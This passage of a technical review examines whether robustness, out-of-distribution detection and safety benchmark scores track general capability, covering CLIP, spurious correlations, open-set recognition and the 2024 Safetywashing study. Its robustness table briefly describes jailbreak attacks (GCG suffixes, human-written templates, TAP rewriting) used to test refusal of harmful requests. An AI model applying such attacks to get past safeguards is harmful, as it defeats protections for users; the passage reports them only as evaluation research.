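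Miller and colleagues proposed a theory that explains some of these differences. In their model, a shift weakens the difference between two classes by a factor α, changes the amount of noise by a factor γ, and pushes the centre of each class in a random direction, with a strength β. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probit-scaled accuracies of a linear classifier satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(shifted) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(standard)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

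where σ is the original noise level and d is the number of inputs. The right-hand side limits how far a classifier can be from the line. With 100,000 inputs, the limit is about 32 times tighter than with 100, because the effects of a random push on many inputs mostly cancel out.

The result assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who knows the model can choose a direction in which the small effects add up instead, so two equally accurate models can have very different adversarial robustness. Training on other data can also give a model information about the shift and raise its accuracy above the line. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect standard accuracy to predict accuracy well under accidental, unrelated shifts but poorly under attack. However, the proof covers only linear classifiers and data that form two bell-shaped clusters, and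 Miller and colleagues did not intend it as a general account of how models behave on photographs.

### Models trained on web data

The largest departures from the ImageNet trend came from CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learn from a very large set of images paired with text. CLIP can classify photographs without training on ImageNet by comparing each one with written descriptions of the classes, a method called zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, the best result Taori and colleagues had found was a reduction in the gap from 8.6 points to 7.5, or about 13%.

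The gains did not extend to every kind of robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models to shifts other than natural ones. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on a repeat of CIFAR-10 and found them only slightly above the line relating accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy.

CLIP's robustness may come from having trained on pictures much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then training new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same performance, so close matches between training and test pictures cannot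 explain all of CLIP's advantage.

The range of pictures in the training data seems to matter more. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective as the main causes of CLIP's robustness. Replacing captioned ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a collection with a different mix, changed robustness substantially. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that models trained like CLIP on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust. Robust CLIP models lost some of their advantage after further training on ImageNet.

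If broad data is the cause, ImageNet accuracy may be an unfair baseline. Suppose an ImageNet model and a web-trained model both score 70% on ImageNet, but on sketches the first scores 50% and the second 65%. Measured against the ImageNet trend, the web-trained model has 15 points of effective robustness. But that model was trained on images from a different source, and it might score 85% on held-out images from that source. Its ImageNet score then understates its general ability, so the trend predicts too low a score on sketches. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, corrected for this by predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on several test sets, which together cover the sources of all the models' training data. This correction reduced CLIP's advantage.

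These findings are compatible. CLIP learned from a wider variety of pictures and did not simply memorise near-copies of the test images, and standard accuracy on more varied pictures predicts part of its robustness. This makes CLIP a weaker counterexample on the question of differential progress. Its robustness exceeded what ImageNet accuracy predicted, but came from general-purpose training on broad data, which companies had commercial reasons to pursue anyway.

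Models trained on web-scale data also make older tests harder to interpret. An ImageNet classifier has seen few pictures of falling snow, while a model trained on much of the web has probably seen many, so artificial snow may not be much of a shift for it. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced an out-of-distribution benchmark designed for web-scale vision models. Researchers now also run corruption tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several such studies as evidence that these models can still be fragile, but notes that the studies mainly test perception and reveal less about how reliably the models reason.

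### When higher accuracy predicts worse performance

A classifier can also score well by learning the wrong thing. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most training pictures of cows show pasture and most pictures of camels show sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Researchers call such a shortcut a spurious correlation. Suppose the background gives the right answer in 95% of ordinary pictures but only 20% of pictures from a new region. A model that uses only the background would get those scores, while a model that uses only the animal might score 85% in both places. Standard accuracy would favor the first model, even though it does much worse in the new region.

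Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the Camelyon17 tissue images. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every one of the ten groups, models with higher standard accuracy, measured at the familiar hospitals, had lower accuracy at the new one. Because these models covered only a narrow range of standard accuracy, the team trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that encourages models to rely on different features. The downward trend then became obvious among the stronger models, while among the weaker ones accuracy at the new hospital rose with standard accuracy.

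The team then showed how easily a study could miss these downward trends. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten groups together, the trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with similar standard accuracy but very different shifted accuracy. An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern and no trade-offs. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods.

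*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the trend, making standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Organisations that train on large, loosely checked datasets have both of these problems, but the effect will not necessarily be strong enough to outweigh the usual benefits of accuracy.

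Many benchmarks show accuracy on the line, which is puzzling if shortcuts are a serious problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In the cow example, the new pictures must contain enough cows on sand for the shortcut to do harm. The team checked the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets are poor tests for shortcuts.

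This criticism means that researchers cannot conclude from a collection of benchmark datasets that accurate models rarely depend on shortcuts, because the datasets would look much the same if those models often did. A dataset of foggy pictures can still show how models perform in fog, even if it reveals nothing about shortcuts.

Averaging results across a benchmark can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for images on which the usual trend fails. It found groups in which higher standard accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy, some of them making up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that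 were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

Any search for images that break a trend will find some by luck. The X-ray result is more persuasive than an arbitrary collection of pictures because the patients share a diagnosis that a hospital could check separately. It is also a more direct safety concern than a small change in average accuracy, because a hospital that upgraded to the model with the best overall score could put an identifiable group of patients at greater risk.

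### What a correlation across models can establish

A high R² means the line accounts for most of the variation in shifted accuracy among the models in the sample, so it depends partly on how much those models differ. Suppose shifted accuracy rises by 1.11 points for each point of standard accuracy, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models are spread evenly between 35% and 83% standard accuracy, R² is about 0.98. If they are spread evenly between 78% and 83%, R² is about 0.39 with the same scatter. A company choosing among the best available models is in the second situation, and differences in robustness that are hardly visible in the full plot could determine which model is safest.

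The choice of models also determines which behaviours researchers can observe. Most published classifiers share similar training data, and their developers selected them for high standard accuracy. The Camelyon17 results show that this kind of selection can discard more robust models. A strong correlation among published models therefore shows what current methods tend to produce, but it doesn't rule out a method that would produce more robust models.

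The correlation also doesn't identify what caused a gain. Suppose a safety team invents a training method to improve accuracy on foggy pictures, the method also improves accuracy on clear ones, and every developer adopts it. The new models all move up along the line, with an effective robustness of zero, and look the same on the plot as models that improved for unrelated reasons. Researchers need to train the same network with and without the method to find out what it contributed.

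## Comparisons across models: out-of-distribution detection and ordinary accuracy

Researchers have studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs by comparing many models and by retraining single networks under different conditions. More accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting these inputs. But this correlation is weaker than the one between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and it depends on which models and which kinds of unfamiliar input a study includes.

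### Open-set recognition and two simple scores

Much of the evidence comes from open-set recognition, a field closely related to OOD detection. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that covers both, defines open-set recognition as a task in which a classifier must both label images from the classes it learned and detect images from any other class. Researchers usually build a test by splitting a dataset's classes. With CIFAR-10, for instance, they train on six of the ten classes and add the other four at test time. Closed-set accuracy is the share of correct labels on the six familiar classes, and the usual measure of detection is again AUROC.

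Tests of OOD detection usually take anomalies from a different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10, so the anomalies differ in style as well as content. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tried methods from each field on the other's tests and found that a method that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other.

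The usual baseline in both fields is Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which uses the largest softmax probability. One weakness, described in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023), is that the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A common alternative is the maximum logit, the largest of the raw scores that go into the softmax. The softmax keeps only the differences between these scores. If one image gets logits of 10, 5 and 5 for three classes and another gets 5, 0 and 0, both have a top probability of 98.7%. But their maximum logits are 10 and 5, so a maximum-logit detector treats the second image as less familiar.

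### The correlation on small datasets and on ImageNet

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting unknown classes, although one might expect them to fit their training classes so closely that they force everything into them. They trained a small network in three ways. The first was ordinary training with the softmax baseline. The second, ARPL, learns points that represent what each class is not, and uses an image's distance from them to measure how familiar it is. The third, ARPL+CS, also generates "confusing samples" to stand in for unknown classes. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, where the network learns 20 classes and is tested with 180 unknown ones. Closed-set accuracy and detection AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the results lay on a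 straight line.

This figure pools results from several datasets. A hard dataset can lower both scores for every method, so some of the correlation may come from differences between datasets rather than between classifiers. A dataset can also be hard for one task and easy for the other. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) includes a test whose known classes are dog breeds and whose unknown classes are very different from dogs. The paper describes this test as hard for ordinary classification and easy for detection.

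Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every model was tested on the same images. They tested published classifiers from several families, including ResNets, EfficientNets and a vision transformer (ViT), all of which label the usual 1,000 classes. For the unknown images, they used the category tree of the larger ImageNet database to choose 1,000 classes close to the familiar ones (the Hard set) and 1,000 far from them (the Easy set). The correlation between ordinary accuracy and detection of the unknown images was 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. The vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen classes.

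### Better training of a single network

The team also changed how they trained one network on TinyImageNet, using standard techniques from image classification. Each row of the table adds to or replaces part of the previous recipe:

| Change | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, softmax score | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Maximum logit instead of softmax | 64.3% | 69.6% |
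| 200 passes, with a smoother learning rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start to training, and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Techniques for classifying familiar images thus also made the network better at detecting unfamiliar ones. But higher accuracy may not explain all of the gain. Between the second and fifth rows, AUROC rose by about half a point for each point of accuracy. In the next row it rose by almost three points per point of accuracy, and nearly all of that rise came after the team added label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right answer. Label smoothing may therefore improve the confidence scores directly.

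Across six standard tests, the improved baseline with the maximum logit averaged 15.6 points higher than the baseline in earlier papers. It beat the best published method on four of the six. Part of this improvement came from correcting an unfair comparison. The old TinyImageNet baseline of 57.7% came from a network trained for only 30 passes through the training data, and training for 100 passes alone raised it to 68.9%.

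The apparent benefit of ARPL+CS on TinyImageNet therefore depends on the baseline:

| Comparison | Baseline | ARPL+CS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in earlier papers | 57.7% | 78.2% | +20.5 points |
| Baseline retrained with the settings from the ARPL work | 68.9% | 78.2% | +9.3 points |
| Both with improved training, baseline using the maximum logit | 83.0% | 82.5% | −0.5 points |

When both were trained better, their average scores over the six tests differed by only 0.03 points. ARPL+CS seems to have helped only when the network was weakly trained. Vaze and colleagues note that papers on open-set recognition often leave out closed-set accuracy, which makes it hard to tell how much of a published gain came from better classification.

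Detection depends on more than how well a network classifies. Even with better training, OSRCI, which trains a classifier on generated images of imaginary unknown classes, improved only from 58.6% to 62.6% on TinyImageNet. On a test with bird species, two ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy, but the one with ordinary training and the maximum logit scored 88.3% at detecting the easier unknown species, while the ARPL network scored 83.5%.

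### Why accuracy and detection might rise together

Vaze and colleagues offer one explanation based on calibration. Given unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when a network is perfectly calibrated. If more accurate networks are closer to perfect calibration, their low confidence is a more reliable sign of a likely error, and perhaps of an unfamiliar image. The step from errors to unfamiliar images is the weakest, because calibration concerns only images from the familiar classes. A network can be perfectly calibrated on those and still give a confident label to everything else.

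Their other explanation concerns the size of a network's internal features. Before its final layer, a network turns an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the logit for class j is zⱼ = wⱼ · Φ(x), where wⱼ is a list of learned weights. The loss for an image of class c is

L = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network with two classes gives the right class a logit of 4 and the wrong class 0, the loss is 0.018, and doubling the features reduces it to 0.0003. If it instead gives the right class 0 and the wrong class 4, the loss is 4.0. Doubling the features then raises the loss to 8.0, and halving them lowers it to 2.1. Training therefore favours large features for images that the network classifies easily and small ones for images that it gets wrong. If unfamiliar images resemble the difficult ones, they will have small features too.

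Vaze and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, known and unknown classes had features of similar size at the start of training, but the features of the known classes then grew much more. The maximum logit keeps this information and the softmax removes most of it, which would explain why the maximum logit detected unknown classes better in their experiments. If this explanation is right, the maximum logit will fail to detect an unfamiliar image that strongly activates the features of a known class, because that image will also have a large logit.

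### Larger comparisons

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 published ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to avoid the bias of ImageNet-O, an earlier collection of unfamiliar objects chosen to fool ResNet-50, on which every other model did better. For each classifier, they ranked thousands of ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000 from easiest to hardest, based on its average confidence on each class. They then used different images from the same classes to build tests at 11 levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance.

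The Spearman correlation between accuracy and average AUROC, which compares the models' rankings on the two measures, was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the level of difficulty. As with R² for accuracy under shift, some of this drop is expected because these models differ less in accuracy. Still, someone choosing between the best classifiers learns little about detection from their accuracy.

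A more useful measure for that choice was how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. Galil and colleagues found that this measure's correlation with out-of-distribution detection was only 0.4 to 0.5 across all 525 models, but 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. A hospital choosing between two accurate classifiers might learn more from how reliably their confidence is lower on wrong answers than from a small difference in accuracy.

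The survey also casts doubt on the maximum logit as a general replacement for softmax. Using the maximum logit made detection worse for most of the 525 models. But it improved detection by 10.6% for one large vision transformer, and that was the best combination tested. The advantage Vaze and colleagues found for the maximum logit may therefore depend on the networks and training methods they used.

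Wang and colleagues state that OOD detection improves with accuracy on small datasets but worsens as accuracy rises on large ones, which disagrees with both ImageNet comparisons above. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues mainly compared training methods on the same type of network, while the other studies compared many published networks. A training method can improve detection while somewhat reducing accuracy, even if more accurate networks are usually better at detection.

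Their small-scale results contain an example. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 95.5%, and one trained with ARPL+CS had 91.0%. Using the maximum logit, the less accurate network was slightly better at detection, with an average AUROC over six outside datasets of 95.1%, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary one. This also shows that the positive relationship on small datasets has exceptions.

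### New kinds of object, new styles and degrees of difference

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new class, which researchers call a semantic shift, or because a familiar class looks different, which they call a covariate shift. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car's vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight, so a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. Many OOD tests mix the two. If a network trained on tiny photographs flags pictures of house numbers, it may be reacting to their texture and colours rather than to the digits.

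Wang and colleagues therefore tested the detection of new classes separately from the detection of altered images of familiar classes. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with the maximum logit as the detection score, AUROC was 80.3% on the easier new ImageNet classes and 75.1% on the harder ones. For altered images, AUROC was 86.7% on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R but only 67.9% on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C.

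The low score on ImageNet-C may not be a fault, because a more robust classifier can get a lower detection score on the same images. If it still recognises a dog in light fog, it does not need to flag the image. Wang and colleagues proposed outlier-aware accuracy to take this into account. It counts an accepted image as a success if the label is right, and a flagged image as a success if it comes from the shifted data and the classifier would have mislabelled it. For a company that needs to know whether to trust a label, this is closer to the right goal than separating altered photographs from ordinary ones.

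New classes can also be close to the familiar ones or far from them. Galil and colleagues included viceroy butterflies, which look almost the same as monarchs, one of the usual ImageNet classes. Every model in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. But the largest differences are not always the easiest to detect. In one of Vaze and colleagues' tests, a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 77.7% for detecting the objects in CIFAR-10 but only 73.5% for random noise, which looks much less like the training images.

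Sometimes it is unclear whether an image is new. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that is then shown a poodle. The poodle is familiar if the classes are dogs and cats, but unknown if they are breeds. The two training classes are not enough to determine which is meant, so a detection score depends on which answer the benchmark's designers chose.

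In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) sorted classes into familiar and unfamiliar in several ways, based on their similarity in meaning to the training data. They found that the measured performance of detection methods changed with the benchmark. Bisgin and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested worked well on unknown classes that had supplied examples during training, but tended to perform poorly on unknown classes that were new to the network. A high score on the first kind of class can therefore mislead readers about how well a detector handles unanticipated hazards, which were one of the main reasons for studying detection as a safety problem.

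### The objection that classifiers learn the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores and larger networks cannot fully solve these problems. A network trained only on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of the features that the network associates with cats, the network may confidently label it a cat. Low confidence means that the network cannot decide between the labels it knows, which is different from the image belonging to none of them.

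In their experiments, networks were often unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes networks unsure of the label. Confidence scores separated these photographs from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, an unknown class, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

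BART, a language model, was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, yet with the same setting, detectors based on its confidence accepted more than 95% of examples from one outside dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. The SNLI result may be harmless, since that dataset poses the same problem with the same labels. The QNLI result is a clearer failure, because that dataset pairs questions with sentences.

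Some detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, rather than using the network's confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features.

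The team estimated how much any such detector could achieve by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new ImageNet classes. A non-linear detector, or one that uses earlier layers of the network, might find differences that the linear classifier missed, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible. But the best practical detectors consistently did worse than the linear classifier, and larger networks closed the gap slowly.

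Modelling the familiar data directly does not remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives lower probability to values further from 0 in either direction, so a detector based on it flags −3 as strongly as 3. But unfamiliar inputs are mostly on the right, and the best detector simply flags high values. The AUROC is

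Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² ≈ 85.5%

for the detector based on the perfect model and Φ(√2) ≈ 92.1% for the one that flags high values, where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Choosing the better detector requires some knowledge of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, and a more accurate model of the familiar ones does not supply it.

Accuracy cannot guarantee good detection, but the two usually correlate. A network trained to separate a thousand classes learns many more features than one trained only on cats and dogs, and some of those features will also distinguish unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues accept that larger models and broader pretraining reliably improve detection scores. A confidence score can also be useful even if it doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly, as long as it ranks most unfamiliar images below most familiar ones. The remaining errors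 matter most where the detector is the only safeguard, because a confident label on an unknown object triggers no warning.

### Which detection gains count as safety progress

The 2022 plot of accuracy against anomaly detection showed the same upward trend, and these studies help interpret results that lie above it. A higher AUROC alone does not show differential safety progress, because some published gains disappeared once researchers trained the baseline equally well, using techniques from ordinary work on image classification. A fair test of a new detection method needs a well-trained classifier with the same closed-set accuracy as the baseline, and a comparison with both simple scores, since neither is best for every network.

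Some gains could pass that test, because networks with similar accuracy can differ by several points of AUROC, and many detection methods change only the anomaly score. Galil and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between accuracy and detection among the most accurate models, so detection research could still matter for the models companies are most likely to choose. The evidence for such gains is strongest when the unknown classes are new in meaning and were not used to train the detector.

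Li and colleagues' results make it harder to separate safety research from capabilities research. The results imply that much of the remaining error comes from features that a network never learned, which no scoring rule can recover. One of the few remedies Li and colleagues recommend for classifier-based detectors is extensive pretraining over many classes, which is also a standard way to make a model more capable.

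## Comparisons across many benchmarks: the 2024 safetywashing study

Each comparison so far used one kind of robustness test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied one method to dozens of safety benchmarks, including several for robustness, and found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rise closely with general capabilities. The study continues the 2022 proposal. Mazeika co-wrote the study, and Hendrycks supplied the idea for it.

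Safetywashing means presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions without the information needed to answer them and another set with it. The second set mainly tests reading comprehension, and scores on it rise with capability. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind still reported results on this second set as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

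### From benchmark scores to a capability score

The method starts with a table with one row per language model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They tested 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and separately 27 base models, which lack that training.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, so the team first rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight, then

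capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

where the squares of the weights add up to one. This weighted sum is the first principal component.

The last step compares this score with a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score is always safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between the two. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 90% means 0.90, and the rest of this section does the same.

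The table below applies the method to five models with invented scores:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Common sense | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 60% | −2.04 | 25% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 55% | −1.24 | 35% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 65% | −0.38 | 30% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 70% | 1.61 | 45% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 40% | 75% | 2.06 | 55% | 60% |

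Model E's knowledge score is 20 points above the average of 60, and the standard deviation of that column is 14.1, so its rescaled score is 1.41. Its rescaled scores for maths and common sense are 0.71 and 1.41. The analysis gives the knowledge, maths and common sense benchmarks weights of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.57, so Model E's weighted sum is 2.06. These sums, one per model, account for 85% of the variation in the three capability columns.

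The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For attacks resisted, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. By this method, a developer could raise the truthfulness score simply by building a more capable model, but could not expect the same for resistance to attack.

In the real data, the first component captured 70.8% of the variation for chat models and 78.3% for base models. Ren and colleagues also estimated the computing power used to train each model. For base models, this estimate had a correlation of 96.5% with the capability score, even though the score is calculated only from test results. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

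### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues give two correlations for comparison. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure similar skills, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% across the chat models. The team treated correlations below 40% as low.

The 67.5% figure sets the bar somewhat too low, because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while the capabilities correlation compares a single benchmark with a combination of 12. Combining benchmarks cancels some of their individual quirks, which raises correlations. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.675, the first component would capture

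(1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 ≈ 70%

of the variation, close to the reported share. A thirteenth benchmark of the same kind would then have a correlation of 0.675/√0.70, or about 81%, with the combined score. A safety benchmark near 81% therefore looks like an ordinary capability benchmark, while one at 65% has more that is its own. Even so, MATH, one of the 12 benchmarks that make up the score, reached only 61.5% for chat models.

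### The robustness results

The study's eight main robustness tests fall into two groups:

| Test | Type of input | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that older classifiers got wrong | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language problems written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language problems with typos, swapped words and similar changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of problems with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
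| GCG | Harmful requests with an ending found by computer search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes calculated from the model's gradients | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model rewrote repeatedly | −42.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. The three jailbreak tests use requests from HarmBench, a collection of 410 behaviours that violate laws or norms. The score is the share of attacks that fail.

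ANLI's creators built it much as ImageNet-A was built, by having people write problems that the leading language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, got wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that both sets may once have captured something distinct but no longer do. The ImageNet-A result also fits the bent curve that Taori and colleagues found in 2020, since the bend doesn't affect a rank correlation.

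AdvGLUE's alterations to the GLUE problems seem to have made little difference to the correlation with capability, which was already 61.7% for the unaltered problems. AdvGLUE++ is harder to classify because its correlation of 45.8% is above the study's threshold for a low correlation but well below the level of a typical capability benchmark.

Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests are more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. PGD is dynamic because it calculates new pixel changes for each model. But all three jailbreak sets were static transfer attacks, which reuse prompts prepared on other models. What the tests reward may explain the language results equally well. ANLI and AdvGLUE reward correct answers to difficult questions, while the jailbreak tests reward not producing harmful content.

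A model can avoid producing harmful content by refusing or by being unable to do what the attacker wants. This may explain why the correlations were much more negative for base models, at −61.5% for GCG, −78.7% for TAP and −79.2% for human jailbreaks. Chat models have usually had some refusal training, which could weaken the link between being able to help an attacker and doing so. A correlation of −42.8% means that more capable models tended to do worse, not that the score is unrelated to capability.

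### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Calibration is the clearest case where the choice of metric changes the result. Across image models, the Brier score's correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 98.5%, while that of root mean square (RMS) calibration error was 15.2%. For chat models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the correlations were 95.5% and 20.1%. Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher meant better calibrated.

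A short derivation shows where the difference comes from. Let C be a model's confidence in its chosen answer, and let H be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among answers with confidence c, let a(c) be the share that are right. The gap between confidence and outcome can be split into two parts:

c − H = (c − a(c)) + (a(c) − H)

Squaring this and averaging over the answers with confidence c removes the cross term, because H has an average of a(c). The average of (a(c) − H)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a(c)(1 − a(c)). Averaging over all levels of confidence then gives

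Brier score = E[(a(C) − C)²] + E[a(C)(1 − a(C))]

The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, approaches zero as a model approaches perfect accuracy, regardless of its calibration. This derivation covers only confidence in the chosen answer, while the paper's formal definition of the Brier score averages over every possible label. The two versions agree when there are only two labels.

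The refinement term is usually much larger, as two invented models show:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 84% |
| Confidence in every answer | 81% | 94% |
| RMS calibration error | 5 points | 10 points |
| First term | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Refinement term | 0.1824 | 0.1344 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.144 |

Model Y is twice as overconfident as model X but has the better Brier score. A developer who reported only that score could present a model that is more accurate but worse calibrated as an advance in calibration. If researchers compare two ways of adjusting the confidence of one fixed model, accuracy stays the same and the Brier score can be a fair measure of calibration.

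RMS calibration error correlated more strongly with accuracy in some cases than in others. For chat models, the correlation was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, which is above the study's threshold of 40%. It fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, a simple rescaling of a model's confidence.

Calibration error correlates less with capabilities than the Brier score does, but it omits the refinement term, which also contains information that matters for safety. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. One states 80% confidence in every answer. The other is 100% confident in half of its answers, which are all right, and 60% confident in the rest, of which 60% are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence levels help a user decide which answers to check. The second model also has the better Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.16.

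### The attack result for image models

The −41.8% for PGD comes from 63 adversarially trained models, while Ren and colleagues measured ImageNet-A on standard classifiers. Their appendix lists 64 adversarially trained models, of which 52 are versions of four networks, trained at different strengths or with different limits on the attack.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so varying its strength can produce a negative correlation even if better networks are more robust. In this invented example, each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then accuracy under attack:

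| Strength of adversarial training | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 68%, 5% | 76%, 8% |
| Medium | 62%, 20% | 72%, 28% |
| Heavy | 52%, 30% | 63%, 38% |

At every training strength, the larger network does better on both measures. But the rank correlation across all six models is −49%, because stronger training moves the two measures in opposite directions. The negative correlation mostly reflects the researchers' choice of training strengths. It cannot show whether improvements in general image recognition help against attacks when training stays the same.

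### Gaps in the sample

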